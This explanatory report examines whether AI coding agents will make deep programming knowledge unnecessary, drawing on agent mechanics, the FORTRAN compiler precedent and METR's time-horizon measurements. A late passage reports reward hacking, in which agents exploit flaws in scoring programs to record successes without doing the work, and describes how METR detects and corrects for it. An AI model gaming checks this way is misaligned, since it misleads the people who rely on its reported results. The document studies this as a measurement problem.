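# Will AI-written code become good enough to make deep programming knowledge unnecessary?

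## What is being forecast, and what counts as deep programming knowledge

Programming means giving a computer instructions in a language with exact rules. Until recently, people typed nearly all of these by hand, with tools that at best completed the line they were on. Now a person can describe a change in ordinary English and have a coding agent make it. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results.

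Some people who build and use AI coding tools expect that most people who make software will soon not need deep programming knowledge, while others think that AI will take over only the typing of code. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "engineering" covers more work than "coding" and "unnecessary" can mean at least three things.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

A language model only produces text. In *How coding agents work*, the software engineer Simon Willison explains how that text turns into action. The software around the model gives it instructions, normally hidden from users, that list the available tools and how to request them. A tool might run a terminal command. When the model's output contains such a request, the software runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing between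 calls, and the model produces the next step. Willison says a basic version of this software takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work.

Anthropic, which makes the model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, gives a worked example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file that handles logins. (A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result.) On its first turn the agent runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the file that contains the tests. On the third turn it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn it reports the fix without requesting a tool, and the loop ends. Throughout, the user can stop the agent, correct it, or choose which actions need permission, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

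On a team, the fix then has to get into the shared code. This happens through a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the program. GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, has an agent called Copilot that can prepare the pull request as well as the fix. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes how a developer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a requested change. The agent creates a separate branch of the code, opens a draft pull request, adds its changes as it works, and finally asks the developer for a review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, that developer's own approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve the change before anyone can merge it.

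People act at two points here, when they make the request and when they review the result. In between, tests guide most of what the agent does, and it can react only to a failure that some test or command reveals.

### What can improve

Agents can get better through the model, the harness or post-training. The harness is everything around the model that lets it work: instructions, tools, memory, tests, checks, and rules for when to stop or ask. Post-training happens after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model carries out tasks. Outsiders can rarely tell a better model from better post-training, because companies release the two as one product. In Heavybit's *The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, however, Willison attributes the jump in 2025 to Anthropic and OpenAI spending practically the whole year training their models for code.

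The harness matters too, because a long session eventually overflows the amount of text the model can take in at once. Claude Code then replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which can lose early instructions, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads every session. Other parts of a harness only make up for a model's weaknesses. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a talk that his team had deleted over 80% of its standing instructions for the model Opus 5, according to Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026). Much of the deleted text had corrected mistakes that the new model no longer made. When the team removed all the instructions as an experiment, the model did slightly better still, but Cherny keeps some because they make the product behave as users expect. Most of the remaining harness code deals with safety, permissions, automatic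 analysis of code, and the user interface. If that pattern holds, stronger models will need less advice on how to program, and the parts of a harness that last will be those that limit and check what the models do.

### What it takes to tell a good fix from a bad one

Anthropic's example ends when the tests pass. Suppose the tests had failed because the program logged people out an hour early. It was comparing a time in UTC, the world's reference clock, with a time on the server's local clock. At least three edits would make the tests pass. The agent could convert both times to UTC. It could add an hour to every session, which works until the clocks change. Or it could delete the expiry check, which would work if no test covers expired sessions.

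The quality of code has several sides, and these edits come apart on them:

- **Correctness** means that the code gives the right result in every case, including the cases that nobody tested. Adding an hour fails here as soon as winter comes.
- **Security** means that nobody can misuse the program. Without the expiry check, a stolen login works for ever.
- **Maintainability** is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend the code later. An agent that pasted the right conversion into six different files would leave a correct program that is harder to change.
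- **Fit to purpose** means that the program does what its users need. Sessions might now last exactly the hour that the request asked for, on a hospital ward where staff share one computer and need it to log them out after five minutes.

A passing test is evidence of correctness in the cases that it covers. It is weak evidence about the rest.

Deep programming knowledge is what a person uses to fill that gap, and it has four parts. Judging code means reading the edit and noticing that the expiry check is gone. Designing a system means deciding, for example, that one component should manage all session times and that every time should be in UTC, so that the same bug doesn't appear in the next file. Specifying means stating what the program must do precisely enough to separate a right result from a wrong one. "Stop logging people out early" permits all three edits, while "A session ends sixty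 minutes after the last action, by UTC, and the program refuses it afterwards" permits only the good one. Diagnosing failures often starts before any test fails, as when a few customers complain that the site keeps logging them out and somebody has to trace the problem to two clocks that don't match.

Institutional knowledge differs from programming skill, though people often group them together. It is what the people in an organisation know about its systems, customers and past decisions, and much of it is unwritten. For example, a large client may have negotiated overnight sessions five years ago and relied on a workaround ever since, so that an otherwise correct fix to the login code would lock out its night shift. An excellent programmer who joined yesterday wouldn't know that, and an AI agent wouldn't have that information unless someone had written it down where the agent could read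 it. This matters for the forecasts because an AI could equal the best programmers alive and still break this client's logins.

### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

The forecast that AI will make programming knowledge unnecessary could mean that nobody will need to write code, that nobody will need to read it, or that nobody involved will need to understand programming at all. If agents write all of a firm's code and engineers read every change, only the claim about writing holds. If the engineers stop reading the code and guide the agents using design documents and test results, the claim about reading also holds, but the firm still employs engineers who understand programming.

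Which of these is true depends on the software as much as on the agent. For example, someone who wants a script to sort copies of their holiday photos by place can describe it to the agent, check the folders, say what is wrong, and check again. No person writes or reads the code, and the owner doesn't need to know what a variable is. If a picture of Lisbon ends up in the Madrid folder, the owner can move it.

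A payment system is different. Suppose a shop's app sends a charge to the bank, the bank takes the money, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The app tries again, and the customer pays twice unless both attempts carry the same identifying number and the bank's system checks for it. A good agent may well add that number unasked, but whoever accepts the work has to know that confirmations can get lost, or they won't know to look for the number. So the claim that nobody needs to understand programming fails. The claim that nobody needs to read code also fails if the tests never cut the connection, because the tests then pass with or without the protection and only the code shows whether it is there. (A better test would also show it, but asking for one takes the same knowledge.) The claim that nobody needs to write code comes closest to holding, since an engineer who has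 found the fault can usually describe the repair to the agent. It fails when the agent keeps getting the repair wrong and typing it is quicker.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in a payment system. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies can't undo actions on remote systems such as databases, and debiting a stranger's account is one such action.

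In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) uses tolerance for risk to separate software that people can build without reading the code from software that they can't. The first group includes personal software, prototypes that only show an idea to be feasible, throwaway automation where someone checks the results, and cyberattacks, which are meant to do harm. The second includes software for finance, healthcare and aviation. In his account, how much time people should spend on understanding code also depends on how many users a failure would reach, whether it would spread to other systems, and how soon someone would notice it. Better containment and monitoring can therefore reduce the need to read code even if agents don't improve, because they limit the harm from any given mistake.

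### The main positions

Cherny is the best-known proponent of the view that coding is nearly finished as a human skill. Fortune (2026) reported his forecast that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year and be replaced by "builder". Huxiu's editors summarize his later talk as saying that coding is close to solved for most development tasks, and that builders will set themselves apart by finding the right questions, designing products and understanding users. Cherny's own wording has been narrower. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he says that "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do", meaning fairly new and simple codebases. He says it isn't solved yet for customers with very large and complicated codebases, such as NASA.

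Taken strictly, Cherny claims that nobody needs to write code in simple codebases, and he expects the rest to follow. As evidence, he told Platformer that Claude Code had produced all of its own code for over six months. He also partly endorses the claim about understanding. The designer, the product manager and the manager on his team all ship code, and he predicts that a hundred times more people will make software with agents than there are engineers today. But those colleagues work next to some of the most expert users of coding agents, so their success is weak evidence of how a firm with no engineers would do.

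Willison gave his view in November 2026 on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast. Rachitsky (2026), in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, introduces him as a software engineer of 27 years who thinks the last twelve months changed the work more than all the years before. Yet the only skill Willison sees fading is typing out the code. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Lenny’s Podcast*, he credits his engineering skills for how fast he can work with agents, and he has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is good for other people and not just for personal use. He is less settled about reading code. In May, Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, described a "disturbing realization" that his professional work had begun to converge with vibe coding, the practice of accepting an agent's code without looking at it.

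In *What Remains of Software Engineering*, Chris Paxton (2026) accepts that change more cheerfully. He says line-by-line human review is increasingly a waste of time. He would have agents review the code and a person read their report to check that the code change was worth making and goes in the right direction. In his view, people still choose the problems and judge what is good, while agents do the execution.

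Ewerlöf holds that people can't delegate understanding. An AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a human has to answer for what it produces, and in his view nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand. He adds that most of the cost of software comes after its creation, in maintenance, reliability and security. Benchmark scores can't refute his argument about responsibility, but it probably proves less than he wants. Bank directors already answer for software that none of them can read, and they rely on engineers they have reason to trust. It is still unclear whether directors could ever have reason to trust agents and automatic checks without an engineer in between.

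### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Agents are improving quickly but are still unreliable on whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model and 17.9% to 21.3% for the three other models with a score. Anthropic lists the index under knowledge work rather than coding, so it is only indirect evidence about programmers. The same model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, two benchmarks that test coding by agents.

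## The precedent of compilers

Compilers have already made one kind of deep knowledge unnecessary for most programmers. A processor can carry out only very small steps, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another. In machine code, each step is a number. Assembly language replaces the numbers with short names, but the programmer still spells out nearly every step. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that before 1954 people wrote almost all programs in one of these two forms. FORTRAN, released in 1957, let programmers write something close to ordinary algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine code.

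### How programmers came to trust the compiler

Many programmers thought this couldn't work. They saw writing an efficient program as an act of invention, and earlier attempts to automate it had slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. They had also heard a lot of hype. Backus remembers promoters who claimed "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user" for systems that did clerical work inefficiently. He was a party to the quarrel and is harsher on the doubters in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), where he calls them a priesthood who met plans to open up programming with "hostility and derision". But their main objection was about speed, which anyone could measure. Backus's team believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so it treated producing fast programs as the real challenge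 and designing the language as the easy part.

The FORTRAN team also overpromised. In 1954 it wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and it told customers to expect the compiler in about six months. Programmers still have to debug their code, and the compiler took more than two years.

FORTRAN changed the level at which programmers debugged. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first results were wrong, but by studying the output he traced the error to one of his own FORTRAN statements and fixed it, without inspecting the machine's memory. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The FORTRAN team chose this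 example, so the time saved may not be typical.

By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the roughly 66 computers of the model it was written for. Programmers were slower to trust compilers. Early compilers had bugs, and assembly remained the "court of last resort" for working out why a program failed, according to Loukides (2024) in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*. In *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026), the technologist Anil Dash remembers older coders who at first checked the assembly their tools produced but eventually stopped.

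A few people still need the old knowledge. Loukides names those who write device drivers and work on obscure parts of operating systems, and Dash adds the experts who tune games for consoles. Cryptography has also required this knowledge. If a program takes slightly longer on some inputs than on others, an attacker can use the differences to work out a password, so the code must take the same time on every input. Most languages have no way to specify this. Developers therefore had to write these parts in assembly until very recently, when the security firm Trail of Bits extended a widely used compiler to preserve this constant timing, as the firm reports in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025). Better tools can therefore remove the need for the old knowledge even in these exceptional cases, but only after someone who understands the lower layer has built them.

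### Language models as the next step

The computer scientist Matt Welsh builds a forecast on this history in *The End of Programming*, an essay in Communications of the ACM. He supposes that the pioneers of computing believed everyone in the field would always need to understand semiconductors, binary arithmetic and processor design. Yet he would bet that 99% of people who write software today have almost no idea how a processor works. By extension, he expects future computer scientists to struggle with exercises that every student now learns, because AI will write the programs and people will at best supervise. He also expects trained models to replace most programs. Coding agents fit the more modest part of his forecast, that AI will write the programs, since they produce ordinary code that a person could read.

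Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, draws a different conclusion from the same history. The first programmers connected circuits by hand, and their successors flipped switches to enter binary code. Then came assembly, languages like FORTRAN, operating systems that spared programmers from writing their own drivers, and the web. After each step the old skills were "still useful but no longer essential", and there were more programmers than before, because more people bought software as it got cheaper. He expects the same to happen again. If AI makes each programmer ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful programming grow twentyfold, the world will need twice as many programmers. Both figures are suppositions, and if opportunities grew only fivefold, it would need half as many.

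O'Reilly and Welsh can both be right, because O'Reilly is mainly counting programmers and Welsh is describing what they'll know. O'Reilly himself writes that most programmers no longer need much of what earlier generations knew. But the precedent supports Welsh less than it seems to. Compilers made it unnecessary to know machine code, yet the FORTRAN programmer with the 47 statements still had to read the program, design it, specify what it should do and find out why it failed, all in FORTRAN. Deep programming knowledge would become unnecessary only if agents took over work that compilers left to people.

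### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler has to preserve a program's meaning. It may rearrange the program in any way that leaves its behaviour unchanged, but a change in behaviour is a compiler bug. An English request has no such fixed meaning. Trail of Bits gives the example of asking a model to "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching errors, checking the inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log.

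Even exact input can leave a choice open. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a function from C into Python. The function adds one to a whole number, and all three models gave the obvious translation. But whole numbers in C, unlike those in Python, have a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it. Newer models may well point this out. They would still have to find out, by searching the code or asking someone who knows, whether another part of the software relies on what the old program did at the limit.

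Long before language models, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. He also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. He was too pessimistic about using them, since people now get working programs from a sentence or two. His point about nonsense holds up better, because a request can sound clear and still omit an important case.

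Another common objection is that agents don't give repeatable results. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, says he could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs", in a passage quoted on the blog duncan.dev. Language models normally choose each next piece of text partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect on coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they ran six configurations ten times at each of two temperatures on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they still varied with the temperature at zero, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Rounding errors and differences in hardware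 can change the output. Loukides adds that companies keep updating their models, so the same prompt may produce quite different code next year.

Repeatability probably matters less than this suggests. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a blog post, asks readers to imagine a compiler that picks at random which of the processor's storage slots will hold each value. Nobody would mind that the machine code differed each time, because the program would behave the same. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still need checking, because a prompt comes with nothing like the 892-page specification of what Java programs will do. In practice, teams also keep the code that an agent has written and ask for changes to it, so the program isn't generated from scratch each time.

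A more serious difference is that faults in a language model are harder to repair. Ordinary compilers have bugs too, as Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. The testing tool Csmith found many in the parts of C compilers that speed up programs, though none in the corresponding part of CompCert, whose developers had proved it correct. But when someone reports a fault in a compiler, its developers can find the responsible lines, fix them and add a test that keeps the fault from coming back. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers inside a language model. A company can train a model to make a certain kind of mistake less often, but can't guarantee that it will avoid a particular one. A compiler fix also protects everybody who installs the update, while a bug in agent-written code is in one company's program, and a person or tool has to find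 it there.

### Checking only the behaviour

Defenders of the analogy reply that none of this matters if the finished program works. Vivek Haldar argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Developers can write clear specifications, test what the model produces and feed the failures back to it. Fowler, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, compares this to structural engineering, where engineers build in tolerances for what they can't measure.

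The reply works to the extent that the checks cover everything that matters. Dash lists what a team must provide if nobody will read the code: specifications, enough context for the model, the resources for several attempts, and tests, some done by a named person accountable for the result. That person has to judge software without reading it, and whoever writes the specifications has to know which cases to include.

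Trail of Bits describes a user of one of its tools who hit a crash and asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. This stopped the crash but also eliminated the tool's output. Automated tests caught the bad repair, as Haldar would hope, but didn't reveal the cause of the crash. An engineer who had written the original function found it after some minutes of debugging. The user had two files whose names differed only in capitalization, and the user's Mac treated them as the same file.

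In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) work out what it would take to treat a model as a true compiler. In their experimental language, people write only specifications, and the model has to prove that its code meets the specification and that the specification allows exactly one output for each input. A specification for the largest number in a list, for example, must require the result to be in the list as well as at least as large as every item, because otherwise a million would often qualify. With both proofs there is almost never a reason to read the code, although the proofs don't cover running time or faults in the proof checker.

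### Leaks and what they cost

Running time is a standard example of what the programmer Joel Spolsky calls a leak. An abstraction is a simplified picture that lets people use something complicated without thinking about how it works, and in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) Spolsky claims that every non-trivial abstraction fails to some degree. In the database language SQL, for instance, a programmer describes the data they want and the database works out how to fetch it. But some queries run thousands of times slower than logically equivalent ones. Someone who knows only SQL won't know why a page is slow, and Spolsky says such a problem can take two weeks to solve. He concludes that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning."

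If that were the whole story, most programmers would still be learning assembly. Spolsky's law says that leaks exist, but it doesn't give their frequency or cost. Leaks from machine code became rare enough that most teams could ignore them, or find a specialist when one turned up. Whether the same will happen with agents is partly a matter of arithmetic:

expected yearly cost = changes per year × share that need knowledge of the layer below × share of those that the agent fails to repair × cost of each failure

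The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a year and one of them (0.5%) needs knowledge of the layer below. If the agent repairs 90% of such problems itself, one failure remains every ten years on average. The expected loss is $50,000 a year for a payment system, where a failure might cost $500,000, and $50 a year for a small internal tool, where it might cost $500.

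| Share the agent repairs | Failures left per year | Yearly cost at $500,000 each | Yearly cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $500,000 | $500 |
| 90% | 0.1 | $50,000 | $50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | $5,000 | $5 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | $500 | $0.50 |

Suppose the team could pay an expert $20,000 a year to be on call and prevent all the remaining failures. For the internal tool, the expert would cost more than the failures even if the agent repaired nothing. For the payment system, the expert would save the team money until the agent could repair 96% of the problems. Beyond that point the team would lose money on the expert, though a company that couldn't survive a single $500,000 loss might sensibly keep the expert anyway.

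Agents make changes cheaper, so the team may make more of them. At 2,000 changes a year, an agent that repairs 99% of the problems leaves the same $50,000 cost as one that repairs 90% at 200 changes a year. The 0.5% could also be too low, because for someone who directs an agent in English, the layer below is the program's own source code, where problems are much more common than faults in a compiler. The agent's repair rate is probably the hardest number to measure, since a team can't count the leaks that nobody has noticed. A team that believes the rate is 99% when it is 90% will underestimate the cost tenfold.

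## How the length of tasks that AI can complete is measured and extrapolated

An agent that repairs 99% of small faults may repair hardly any large ones, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large the tasks are. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, and many forecasts about programmers start from that chart.

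### Timing people and running agents

METR first writes the tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. Version 1.1 of its collection, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The short ones can be as simple as looking up a fact. One eight-hour task, described in a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor.

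METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR keeps the times of those who succeeded and takes the geometric mean, which treats every doubling alike, so one hour and four hours average to two hours rather than two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this produced no usable time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's figure for those.

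Next, an agent attempts every task six times. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure, and people review the suspicious successes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time the agent takes doesn't count, though it is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds. Combining short tasks doesn't make a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a real multi-hour task might be debugging a system where each repair exposes another fault.

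Before an agent starts, METR's staff have specified the task and written the check for its result. Those are two of the hardest parts of deep programming knowledge. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that agents can write and debug code over many steps, but weak evidence that they can manage without someone who knows what to ask for and how to tell whether the agent has produced it.

### From results to a horizon

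Agents succeed at most short tasks and few long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by β, so success falls more steeply when β is larger.

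METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are even, so the left side of the equation is zero and log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved 1.39/β times. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. The 80% figure comes from a reply on METR's behalf in the discussion of *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results. Going from 320 to 42 minutes takes about 2.9 halvings, so β is about 0.47.

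A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to less than four

In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which for seven months is about 3.3. Growth has been faster since:

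| Period and collection of tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Update of November 2026, longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the difference between the original figures and version 1.1 came from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the set of models also changed slightly. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty.

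By spring 2026 the best models succeeded at nearly every task in the collection, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used much longer tasks, as well as some that need judgement, where models still did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, a figure from The Information, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

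People who extrapolated the older trend were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, a full working week. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after version 1.1 came out, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no return to doubling every seven months so far.

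### How well the trend holds up

The human completion times are the least certain input. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also counts only the people who succeeded, who may have been the quicker ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

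Errors in the estimated task lengths affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would matter more. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, METR has underestimated the length of the hard tasks, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

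Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems, and their version predicted held-out results better. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

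Models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, so it probably exaggerated their progress in those years. It can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, because both models are beyond it. In version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from that November, has one of 320 minutes, which amounts to a doubling every 3.7 months. That is only two models, with wide margins of error (170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5), but it fits the later estimate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

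*How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 was on tasks of one to four hours, a range where the original collection had just 14 tasks, of kinds that AI companies train on. METR has since added tasks, which makes the sample larger but doesn't solve the training problem. A critic of the chart argues in a comment published by Transformer that similar trends on other benchmarks don't settle the matter, because companies tune their models for those too. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. On this evidence, the acceleration is probably real for programming that a machine can check, but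 it is unproven for other programming.

Some recorded successes are also illegitimate because an agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring program and pass without doing the work, which is one form of reward hacking. METR searches the runs for this with language models and keywords, has several people review the results, and corrects the scores. The horizon is sensitive to any cases they miss. If one in five of Opus 4.5's recorded successes were illegitimate at every task length, it would need a recorded success rate of 62.5% to have a true rate of 50%, and on METR's curve its horizon would fall from 320 minutes to about 150. As with the human times, the trend would change only if the problem were worse in some models than in others, which could happen because more capable agents are better at finding flaws.

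*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped trends to version 1.1 and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR reports no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential.

### Almost always right

An agent that fails half the time can still save an engineer hours if the engineer can tell which attempts failed. A team that wants to stop checking the agent's work needs much higher reliability, and METR's formula shows how much shorter the tasks must be to reach it.

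Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If that is about eight times its 80% horizon, close to the ratio for Opus 4.5, then its 80% horizon is an hour and a half, or three halvings shorter. The log-odds of success rise by 1.39 between 50% and 80%, so β is 1.39/3, or 0.46. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and their logarithm is 4.60. Dividing by β gives 9.9 halvings, so the 99% horizon would be 12 hours halved 9.9 times, or 44 seconds.

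An eight-hour day is about 650 times as long as 44 seconds, which is 9.4 doublings. If β stays the same and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an agent reaches eight hours in 34 months, around the end of 2028. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would take five and a half years.

| Chance of success | Length of task, early 2026 | Months until it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | already longer |
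| 80% | 1.5 hours | 9 |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 15 |
| 95% | 9 minutes | 21 |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 34 |

The lower rows are much less trustworthy than the upper ones. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would score 99%. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

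The formula also describes the whole curve with only two adjustable numbers. As a result, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), an agent that improves at the long tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. The 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many halvings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is, so it magnifies any error in the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses several such errors, including a mistake whose correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR thinks the 80% horizons should perhaps be a fifth longer, and finds it hard to rule out that they should be half as long again. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon were half as long again, its 99% horizon would rise from 44 seconds to nearly three minutes, and the 99% horizon would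 reach an eight-hour day seven months sooner.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. It estimates that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The reply from METR's side was that its own figure of 42 minutes is meant to be closer to the random case, and that it wasn't clear why the reanalysis came out so low. If the 80% horizon is 5 minutes, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of a fiftieth of a second. No task is that short, so the estimate, the formula or both must be wrong at that extreme.

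The extrapolation to 99% also covers the range of task lengths over which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the failure rate drops from 11% for 30-minute tasks to 2% for two-minute tasks. If two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as half-hour ones, much of that drop may not happen. But an agent that reached 99% on two-minute tasks might then reach 99% on half-hour tasks very soon afterwards. The 34-month estimate could therefore be much too low or much too high.

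A good harness can make an agent somewhat more reliable without a better model by running it several times and picking out a success with a reliable test, which someone has to write. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, three attempts would include at least one success 99.2% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and repeating those would not have helped.

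### The same agents on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and METR doesn't present them as ordinary work. The people it times start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the codebase would often be much faster, so a task rated at eight hours on METR's scale may take that employee only a few hours. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

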